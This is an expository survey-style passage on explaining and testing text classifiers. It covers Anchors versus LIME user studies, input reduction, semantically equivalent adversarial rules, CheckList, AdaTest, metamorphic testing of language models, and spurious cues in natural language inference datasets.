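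When an anchor applied, its prediction was right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and model. A user who applied LIME's formula to every row was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. A more careful user applied LIME only when the formula gave a high enough probability. The researchers used the test answers to choose a cut-off that made LIME as precise as anchors, which no real user could do. With that cut-off, LIME covered more rows in five of the nine cases and anchors in four.

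A single anchor usually covers few rows, averaging 4.8% of them for the boosted trees in the re-arrest task. The researchers therefore adapted submodular pick to choose anchors that together cover as many rows as possible, and ten of these anchors covered about half the rows.

They then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and re-arrest tasks, each student looked at ten predictions, then one explanation, then a second. Before seeing any explanation and again after each one, the students predicted the model's answers for ten new rows. Each student saw LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. The students also answered questions about two pictures, with one explanation for each. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to make a prediction only if they were very confident.

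| Task and explanations seen | Correct with LIME | Correct with anchors | Attempted with LIME | Attempted with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| First picture, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

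The "correct" columns count only the questions that students attempted. Without explanations, students answered 54.8% to 83.1% of these correctly. They were faster with anchors than with LIME on every task, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

The results support the claim that people can tell when an anchor applies. But students using anchors skipped more questions. Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all questions that they answered correctly. After one explanation in the income task, this was 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, and LIME was ahead in all six rows of the table. Anchors are a better choice when a confident mistake would be harmful, but they leave the user with no prediction for much of the data.

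In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a stricter test with 32 students. The students had to predict the model's answer for every input, so they couldn't gain by skipping the hard ones. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the true answer didn't help. The researchers also measured how well the students did on the same inputs before seeing any explanations.

Anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on film reviews and 5.0 points on the income data, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the margins are wide enough that anchors might still be useful. LIME raised accuracy by a significant 11.3 points on the income data but only 1.0 on the reviews. Hase and Bansal didn't use submodular pick, which might have helped both methods.

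One of the paper's examples shows a limit of rules. A model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the label after "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The label became negative, but the anchor didn't help them predict this because it applies only when "bittersweet" is present.

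*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the participants with a trained model. After 1,000 training examples, the model predicted 88.7% of the classifier's answers without explanations, 93.7% with anchors and 100% with LIME. In the runs with explanations, it received one for each input it was tested on, and LIME's weights can reveal the classifier's answer, so this is a weaker test of understanding than the one with students.

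### Input reduction

A related method asks how much of an input one can delete before the prediction changes. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call it input reduction. At each step, it removes the least important word, and it stops before the label changes. The importance of a word is the fall in the predicted label's score when that word is missing:

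importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here f(y | x) is the score for the predicted label y. On the toy post, the method first removes "God", which has an importance of 0. It then removes "Host", which has an importance of 0.2, compared with 0.7 for "Posting". This leaves only "Posting", the same word that Anchors finds.

This definition needs only the classifier's scores. Reducing a 20-word sentence to one word would take about 210 queries. But Feng and colleagues used gradients to estimate importance in all their experiments, so they tested a white-box method. They report that the gradients selected the same words as removing each word in turn. They also added a beam search to find the shortest possible inputs.

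The remaining words often made no sense. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. It gave the same answer when the question was only "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A model that answers questions about pictures gave the same answer to "What color is the flower?" and "flower?", with almost the same confidence. Reduced questions averaged 2.3 words for both tasks.

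Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 reduced examples from each task, and they did much worse than workers who saw the full versions. On reading comprehension, workers scored 31.7 out of 100 with the reduced versions and 80.6 with the full ones. Workers also saw little difference between the reduced questions and questions cut to the same length by deleting words at random.

A one-word question that still gets the right answer resembles the "What" anchor, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs. Anchors varies the other words and checks that the answer usually stays the same, whereas input reduction finds one short fragment that still gets the answer. "Did" would be an anchor for the Tesla answer only if most altered questions containing "did" received that answer. Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence, because nobody had trained the models to give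 low confidence on fragments. When they trained the models to be less certain on reduced inputs, reading-comprehension questions shrank to an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. The Tesla question, for example, shrank only to "spend Astor money on?"

### Precision depends on the perturbations

An anchor's guarantee covers only the copies that D produces. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example with a model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors found the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins means reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

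Ignatiev and colleagues then trained boosted trees on five datasets and translated them into logical formulas. The translation required full access to the models, but it let a program search every possible input for a counterexample to each anchor. The program found counterexamples to 3.0% of the anchors in the loan data, 80.5% in the income data and more than 99% in two other datasets, including the one on re-arrest.

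These figures make anchors look less reliable than they are, because an anchor fails this test if it has even one counterexample, although the method allows the label to change in 5% of copies. That counterexample may also be a combination of values that no real person has. When simulated users applied anchors to new rows from the same dataset, the anchors were right at least 93% of the time. An anchor is therefore a fairly good guide to similar data, but someone who assumes it holds for every possible input will often be wrong.

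*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested Anchors on decision trees, where the true reasons for a prediction are known, and found that Anchors' explanations often included features the tree had not used. The method also failed to produce explanations that were both short and precise, whether the altered rows resembled the training data or had uniformly random values.

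For text, the released program differs from the published method. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that the program by default replaces words with a fixed marker for an unknown word, not with similar words. This matters for the second toy classifier, which switches to Christianity when "Posting" and "Organization" are both present. Replacement words might reveal that exception, but copies with the marker never contain "Organization", so "Posting" still has a precision of 1.0. The program can also fill the gaps with a language model.

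### Long rules and conflicting rules

If an input lies close to the boundary between two classes, almost any change can alter the label, so only a long rule can keep it fixed. In one income example, the model gave a man a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. The anchor included nine of his 12 attributes, among them his race, sex, country and occupation. Such a long rule shows that the prediction was fragile, but it applies to very few other people. The presence of race and sex in the rule is also weak evidence of a bug, since a rule that includes nearly every attribute will include them too. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

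Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeated the original set-up with three datasets and four kinds of model and found such conflicts in all 12 cases, although Ribeiro and colleagues had thought them unlikely. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input. The longest rule in each case had between 12 and 17 conditions. The check counts a conflict if any possible input satisfies both rules, so a user working with real data would see fewer conflicts.

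Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising the precision threshold when rules conflict. But *ReasonX* (2026) found that requiring more confidence from Anchors lowered the coverage of its rules. The paper's method takes rules from a decision tree that imitates the classifier. These rules were longer than those of Anchors but had higher precision and coverage on average, and the method was 10 to 100 times faster. It sometimes returned no rule because the tree was not confident enough.

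### Repeated words and easy predictions

Lopardo and colleagues also analysed Anchors for text mathematically. They studied an idealised version that considers every possible rule, applied to classifiers that work from word counts and give rarer words more weight. If a classifier doesn't use a word, the idealised version never includes it in an anchor, although the released program sometimes does. For a linear classifier, the idealised version selects the words that contribute most to the predicted label. In their experiments, anchors for neural networks followed a similar pattern, with gradients in place of the linear weights.

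Their most surprising result concerns repeated words. Take a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor should contain both words. But Anchors replaces each occurrence of a word separately, each with a probability of one half. If "very" appears m times and the rule requires only "good", the label survives unless all m occurrences disappear, so the precision is

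prec("good") = 1 − (1/2)^m

For four occurrences, this is 0.9375, so the anchor must also include "very". For five, it is 0.969, which passes the threshold, so the anchor no longer includes "very". The released program behaved this way in their tests. LIME avoids the problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

Repeating a superficial cue can hide it completely. Suppose "Posting" appears five times in a post and the toy classifier labels it Atheism. Even a rule with no conditions would have a precision of 0.969, so any single word would pass the threshold. The program could return "God", a word that has no effect on the classifier.

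The same problem affects any prediction that is hard to change. When a classifier is very confident, many rules pass, and the released program picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap between the program's anchors and the words their theory predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear model of Yelp reviews, the overlap was 0.35 over all positive predictions and 0.80 over those with a probability below 0.75.

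A tester should therefore compare a rule's precision with how often the label stays the same with no rule applied. If a system answered "dog" to 95% of altered questions whether or not they contained "What", the word would not be the cause of the answer. The system would still have a serious flaw, because it would be ignoring the question.

### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors takes a long time when each query is slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) needed an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3 8B, a language model. Their method saves time by keeping unfinished rules from earlier explanations, when they are still general and have a precision of about 0.8.

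For a new input, the method looks for a similar earlier one and retrieves its unfinished rule. It replaces each condition with the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule that required "best" in one review might require "nice" in another. The normal search then adds conditions until precision reaches 0.95. If no earlier input is similar enough, the method runs the full search and stores the result for reuse.

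This reduced the average time for Llama 3 8B to 59 seconds and the number of altered copies by 87%. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the method was 4.6 times as fast as ordinary Anchors on one text task and 2.9 times as fast on another. It was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast with the other models, which included random forests, boosted trees and an image classifier. The rules for Llama 3 8B had about the same precision as before, but their average length rose from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

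Yu and colleagues attribute the longer rules to imperfect matches, which can add conditions that contribute little. A tester could mistake such a condition for a superficial cue. Rerunning the full search on the few predictions with suspicious rules would help avoid this mistake, and would still take much less computation than running it on every input.

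## Testing how predictions respond to changed text: SEARs, CheckList and AdaTest

With SEARs, CheckList and AdaTest, the tester specifies how a prediction should respond to a certain change in the text, then searches for inputs on which the classifier responds differently. The toy classifier of atheist and Christian posts would fail a test that requires its label to stay the same when "Posting" becomes "Posted". LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors instead start with a prediction and look for what produced it.

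Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the requirement as an implication. For a model f and two inputs x₁ and x₂, it has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For paraphrases, R_in means that x₂ has the same meaning as x₁, and R_out means that both get the same label. A pair that meets the first condition but not the second is a violation. One such relation can test a classifier on any amount of unlabelled text. However, the test misses consistent mistakes, since a classifier that gives a review and its paraphrase the same wrong label passes.

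### Finding a paraphrase that changes the answer

The search for SEARs, the replacement rules that Ribeiro and colleagues used to expose brittle models, begins with single examples called semantically equivalent adversaries, or SEAs. A SEA is a paraphrase x' of a text x that gets a different prediction:

SEA(x, x') = 1 if SemEq(x, x') = 1 and f(x') ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

SemEq is 1 when the two texts count as having the same meaning.

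A program generates the paraphrases by back-translation, translating an English sentence into Portuguese and French and then back into English. The translation models assign a probability P(x'|x) to each possible paraphrase x' of the original sentence x. Inaccurate paraphrases get low probabilities, and so do clumsy ones, because the models were trained on ordinary text.

These probabilities are not comparable between sentences. Suppose one sentence has ten equally good versions, including itself, and another has only two. Each version of the first gets a probability of 0.1 and each version of the second gets 0.5, although all of them are perfect paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the original sentence comes back unchanged:

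S(x, x') = min(1, P(x'|x) / P(x|x))

Every version in the example now scores 1. SemEq is 1 when S is at least τ. To set τ, the researchers asked crowd workers which paraphrases kept the meaning and chose 0.0008, the value that best separated their answers. This threshold is lenient, because a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still count as equivalent.

The system that answers questions about pictures gave "pink" for "What color is the tray?" and "green" for all four paraphrases shown in the paper. From highest to lowest score, the paraphrases were "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" The last one is ungrammatical, so a developer would learn little from a changed answer to it.

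### From "What color" to "Which color"

A single SEA might be a fluke, and few people would want to read hundreds of them. The next stage turns each one into rules that apply to many sentences. Take the change from "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?":

1. The program finds the shortest edit that turns one sentence into the other, which is "What → Which".
2. It adds the neighbouring word, giving "What color → Which color".
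3. It replaces words with their parts of speech to make broader rules, such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN".
4. It keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it changes still have the same meaning, according to the score S. This removes "What → Which", which would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
5. It selects a small set of rules that together cause many errors.
6. A person reads the selected rules and rejects any that change the meaning.

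In the fifth step, the program looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximises

Σ max S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the sentence after rule r has changed it. The maximum is over the rules in R, and the sum is over the sentences that the model originally got right. Each sentence counts only once, through the rule that works best on it. The program adds rules greedily, with the same 63% guarantee as submodular pick. Once it has chosen "What NOUN → Which NOUN", the narrower "What color → Which color" adds nothing, because the broader rule already makes all the same changes.

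The chosen rule, which replaces "What" with "Which", turned 3.9% of the picture system's correct answers into errors. For example, the answer to "What color is the jet?" changed from "gray" to "white" when the question began with "Which", probably because every training question began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of the correct answers. Contractions such as "Who is" to "Who's" flipped 3.3%, and those such as "Where is" to "Where's" flipped 2.1%. Together, the four rules flipped more than 10%.

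In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post about the paper, Nie (2019) points out that these percentages mix two quantities. The flip rate is the share of questions that a rule changes, multiplied by the share of those questions that get a new answer. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the British spelling would have changed the answer to every one of them. The flip rate indicates how often users would meet the bug, but a developer also needs the second share to know how badly the model handles the wording.

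### Software against crowd workers and experts

To test whether people could do as well, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 correct predictions from the picture system and 100 from a film review classifier. In one condition, three crowd workers tried to write a SEA for each prediction, with up to ten attempts and immediate feedback. In the second, the program proposed its best candidate. In the third, it proposed five and a worker chose the closest in meaning. Other workers then judged whether each result meant the same as the original. The table shows how often each approach produced a valid SEA.

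| Task | Workers alone | Program alone | Program proposes, worker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 26% | 33% |

The program and the workers often succeeded on different examples. The program made small edits, such as "men" to "males", which changed about six characters on average in the picture questions. The workers changed about 18 and also used details from the pictures, as when one turned "How many suitcases?" into a question about suitcases on a shelf. Back-translation rarely finds changes like that because it tends to keep the structure of a sentence. The method is also limited to sentences, because back-translation works poorly on long texts.

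To test the rules themselves, Ribeiro and colleagues next asked 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten replacement rules for each task. The participants could immediately see how many errors each rule caused. They then read 20 SEARs for each task and accepted those that kept the meaning, though at most ten of the accepted rules counted.

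| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The researchers describe this as three to four times as many mistakes, although the ratio for the picture questions is closer to five. The experts had to think of harmless changes and guess where the model was weak, while the program could test thousands of them.

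The experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for film reviews, but only 8.7 for picture questions. All of these rules had passed the 90% filter, so the filter was a poor test of whether a rule preserved the meaning of picture questions. One rejected rule replaced "are" with "is", producing questions like "Where is the water bottles?" Without the experts, more than half of the reported bugs in the picture system would have been doubtful.

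Nie adds that nobody has a precise definition of "the same meaning", so in practice it means whatever the crowd workers accepted. A test only requires that the correct label stay the same. Changing "is" to "was" alters what a review says, but it shouldn't alter whether the review is favourable.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used the rules to repair both models. They took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, applied them to the training data and retrained the models with the extra examples. Before retraining, the rules turned 12.6% of each model's correct predictions into errors. Afterwards, the figure was 1.4% for the picture system and 3.4% for the review classifier, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. The researchers tested the repair with the same rules they had used for training, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle other rewordings.

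### Answers that contradict each other

A model can also contradict itself across different questions. In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) describe a system that correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?" but "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" They used grammatical rules to derive such follow-up questions from correct answers. When the follow-up raised the number by one, three systems that answer questions about pictures were consistent only 22% to 35% of the time, while guessing "yes" or "no" would be consistent 50% of the time. This is probably because numbers were common in the training answers but appeared in only 0.3% of the questions. Training on derived questions raised overall consistency from 72–75% to 94–95% on new questions of the same kind. On follow-up questions written by people, consistency rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%, so most of the improvement was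 specific to the phrasing of the derived questions.

### CheckList's three kinds of test

The search for SEARs is automatic but covers only rewordings. CheckList covers a wider range of failures by having people write the tests. The tester draws up a table with a row for each ability the model needs, such as understanding negation, recognising names or handling typing errors, and a column for each of three types of test. The tester then tries to write tests for as many cells as possible.

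A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. For negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and filled it with every combination from lists of words, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which is clearly negative. Google's commercial sentiment system failed on 76.4% of these sentences. The CheckList program can use a language model to find words that fit a gap, and the tester picks suitable ones for the lists.

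An invariance test changes the text in a way that shouldn't affect the prediction. One such test changed place names in tweets to airlines, such as "Cuba" to "Canada". A prediction counted as a failure if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Google's system failed on 20.8% of the tweets.

A directional expectation test changes a text and checks whether the prediction responds in the expected direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Like invariance tests, these tests work on unlabelled text.

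The researchers ran the tests on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's systems in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. The table also includes RoBERTa, a research model they trained on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("…but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
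| Past opinion and present opinion | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 11.0% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Random link or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| Negative sentence added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

A failure rate here is a share of the test sentences, so a rate of 100% on one template may correspond to very few real errors if customers seldom write such sentences. It does show that the system lacks the ability being tested, a weakness that held-out accuracy can hide. BERT, another research model, was right on 91.5% of the validation reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end.

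Some tests showed reliance on superficial cues. A reading-comprehension model received short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question "Who is a doctor?" It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. The pattern reversed when "secretary" replaced "doctor".

### Who finds more bugs with CheckList

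Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system. The team had already tested it on public and internal datasets, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. Its members thought of about 30 CheckList tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about.

A more controlled study divided 18 participants with experience in language processing into three equal groups. Each person spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. One group had no guidance, another had a list of abilities to consider, and the third had the list and CheckList's templates.

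| Average per participant | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. Templates produced about 40 times as many examples per test but raised the number of serious bugs found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a small difference for groups of six. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but someone else who rated them independently got almost the same totals.

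### AdaTest: a language model proposes, a person steers

Writing CheckList tests takes imagination and time. AdaTest gives most of the writing to a language model, which was GPT-3 in the experiments by Ribeiro and Lundberg. A test can be a relation between two predictions, but most of their examples simply state which label a text should or shouldn't get. The tester groups tests into topics, and the program works on one topic at a time:

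1. It puts several existing tests, seven by default, into a prompt and asks the language model for more like them. Tests that the classifier fails, or nearly fails, tend to go last because the end of the prompt has the most influence.
2. It submits the suggestions, typically 25 to 150 of them, to the classifier and sorts them by how badly the classifier fails.
3. The tester looks at the first few, discards invalid ones and adds the rest to the topic or to a new subtopic.
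4. The accepted tests become material for the next prompt.

Repeating these steps moves the suggestions towards text the classifier gets wrong. One tester started with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good", with a probability of 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier wrongly rated as positive with a probability of 0.94.

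The tester's main job is to decide the right answer. In a topic for neutral statements about sensitive subjects, the language model suggested "I am tired of being silenced". The program listed it as a failure because the classifier labelled it negative, but that label is reasonable, so the tester ignored it.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. Each had eight minutes per task to find failures in either a sentiment system or a language model that completes sentences. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. They did worse with AdaTest in only one of the 80 combinations of person and task, by a single failure.

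In a second study, 24 people with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that a commercial classifier labelled toxic. They worked for five minutes with a tool that showed predictions as they typed, then for ten minutes with AdaTest, and found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice explains some of the difference, but the researchers estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

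### Repairs that introduce new bugs

AdaTest also has an outer loop for repairs. The developer trains the classifier on the failed tests and then searches for failures again, because a repair can create a new superficial cue. One sentiment classifier had labelled neutral statements about immigration negative. After training on those statements, it labelled almost anything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of tests exposed this, and more training corrected it. Repairing a topic usually took three or four rounds.

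Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with training on examples from CheckList's templates. They repaired six topics in the duplicate-question classifier, then tested it on PAWS, a harder collection of question pairs. Accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.9% after training on the template examples but rose to 53.8% with AdaTest. On ordinary validation data, both versions lost less than one percentage point.

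The researchers also worked with a team that was building a classifier to find tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training data. This had raised F1 from 51.4 to 65.6 on one new dataset and from 54.4 to 66.0 on another. About three hours of repairs with AdaTest produced scores of 77.3 and 76.5. Both efforts used the same language model, so the improvement probably came from AdaTest's repeated testing.

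### False alarms in newer methods

AdaVision later adapted AdaTest's loop to images. For text, research in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards testing language models and using other models to write and judge the tests. These methods easily produce huge numbers of apparent failures, and much of the work now goes into checking which are real.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer language models have since replaced. In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 60% genuine. In the other cases, the edit had often changed the meaning, or the program had wrongly treated two equivalent answers as different.

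Cho and colleagues found violations 17% of the time after paraphrasing the input and 16% after back-translation, but also 10% of the time when they submitted the same input twice. A language model can give different answers to identical questions, so many of the violations after paraphrasing may have nothing to do with the new wording. Cho and colleagues don't consider this randomness a major concern, but a tester who wants to attribute a violation to a particular word should still repeat the original query several times first.

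They also compared the violations with the correct answers, which they had for the original inputs. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of all tests. Only 10% of all tests had both a wrong answer and a violation, while in the other 27% the model was wrong but satisfied the relation. In another 11%, the model violated the relation although its original answer was right, so labelled data alone would have missed those violations.

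*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) combines this kind of testing with feature attribution. The method masks each word in turn to find the one that most affects the classifier's score, then asks a language model to rewrite the text with a weaker word in its place. Masking needs only queries to the classifier, and it found vulnerable words better than two methods that use the model's internals.

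The rewritten text must then pass two automatic checks to count as a fair test. First, another model estimates the probability that each version follows from the other, and both probabilities must exceed 0.08. Second, the new version must not be much less natural than the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, can be at most about 35% higher.

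When Chen and Besenk deleted the most important word from film reviews, one classifier's label changed 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the edited reviews both changed the label and passed these checks. Writing a natural sentence mattered more than choosing the right word. Across four models and three tasks, fluent rewriting produced verified failures in 4.27% of attempts, compared with 1.48% for deletion. Choosing the word by its importance instead of at random raised the rate for rewriting only from 3.91% to 4.63%.

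Even the verified failures may not be real mistakes, because the required probability of 0.08 is low. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This passes both checks, but a classifier could reasonably switch from positive to negative. Crowd workers agreed that 94.7% of the texts accepted by the first check kept their label. Their judgments matched the checks much less closely for some crude edits, such as inserting a random word. The two checks together accepted 31.4% of the texts with a randomly inserted word, but people considered only 8.6% of those texts both natural and correctly labelled.

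The problem can be worse when the output is free text. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) derives tests from a model's documented behaviour. Automatic checks flagged 312 possible failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (about 6%).

Having several models check the results may not help if they make the same mistakes. *AdaT²* (2026) uses a language model as an auditor when testing conversational agents. A human expert reviewed 37 test runs of an airline agent, including all seven that had ended in a failure verdict. Auditors from three model families disagreed with the expert on the same two of those seven runs, treating both as real faults when the expert confirmed neither.

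Other designs keep a person in charge while automating more of the work. In the system in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI agents suggest scenarios, look for failures and draft reports. The researchers tried it with 71 students because they wanted auditors who resembled ordinary users rather than security specialists.

### Failures that nobody thought to test

The main objection to a test suite is that it finds only the failures someone thought to look for. The CheckList study supports this, since people given a short list of suggestions tested more than twice as many abilities as people without one. Ribeiro and colleagues, who wrote the list, also missed some tests. Microsoft's team thought of testing hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good", which they had not considered.

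Passing a test can therefore mean very little. All three commercial systems passed CheckList's simple fairness tests, which used sentences like "I am a black woman", but the researchers warned that this didn't show the systems were fair. Ribeiro and Lundberg later used tests of this kind as a starting point for AdaTest, and its first round of suggestions showed that Microsoft's system labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

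AdaTest also found failures in areas CheckList seemed to have covered. Microsoft's system had failed only 4% of the cases in a CheckList test that included clearly positive statements. With AdaTest, participants discovered that the system labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. A template with a fixed tense would never reveal this difference, and few people would think to vary the tense.

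Generated tests therefore partly answer the objection. They help most when the tester has chosen roughly the right topic but not the right sentence. The tester still has to choose the first topic and judge the suggestions, and both depend on what the tester knows. In the study of political statements, participants also wrote on behalf of the other side. People from that side were only half as likely to say they might post those statements themselves. Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that testers should come from the groups that a classifier's mistakes would affect.

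The language model's suggestions also resemble the tests in its prompt. If a tester gave AdaTest a few sentences about God and the Bible to test the toy classifier, AdaTest would probably suggest more sentences about religion. None of these would contain "Posting", so the classifier would label them all Christianity. The tester would soon notice that it mislabels atheist statements, but the tests would not show that the email header was involved. SEARs don't depend on the tester's imagination, but they are unlikely to help here either, because deleting a header is not a paraphrase.

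Even when a test finds a genuine failure, it may not show the cause. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failed test leads to a particular piece of code. The difference in predictions between "like" and "liked" might come from the tense, or from the many neutral sentences in which "like" means "similar to". Changing the tense of other verbs would distinguish between these explanations, while adding more examples of the same failure would not.

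## Confirming that a text classifier uses a suspected cue

A tester who suspects that a word misleads a classifier can check whether the word predicts the label in the training data by counting, given access to that data. Testing whether the classifier relies on the word requires queries that change the word and as little else as possible. Much of the research on the difference between prediction and reliance concerns natural language inference, because researchers already know several of the task's superficial cues and can check whether a method finds them.

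### Known cues in natural language inference

Each example in this task pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

Many crowd workers wrote contradictions by adding a negation, which is quick to do. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MNLI pairs, while always choosing the most common label would get about 35%. Words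 such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. So did "cat" in SNLI, probably because many of the photographs behind its premises show dogs. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained another hypothesis-only model, and its main signs of contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Another known cue is word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever this happens gets the pair right, but it wrongly gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. They then built HANS, a test collection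 in which the rule gives the correct answer for half the examples. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on that half, but their accuracy on the other half was mostly below 10%.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) found that word overlap has a much weaker effect in ordinary MNLI pairs than the HANS result suggests. Among MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, BERT correctly classified 82.5% of those where the right answer was not entailment, compared with 12.9% on HANS. Unfamiliar grammar may account for some of the HANS failures, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives.

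### Cues that a model could use but may not

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that a model could do fairly well without the premise, but it doesn't show whether a model that sees both sentences ignores the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this point in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a simple model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premises by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" became true when they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

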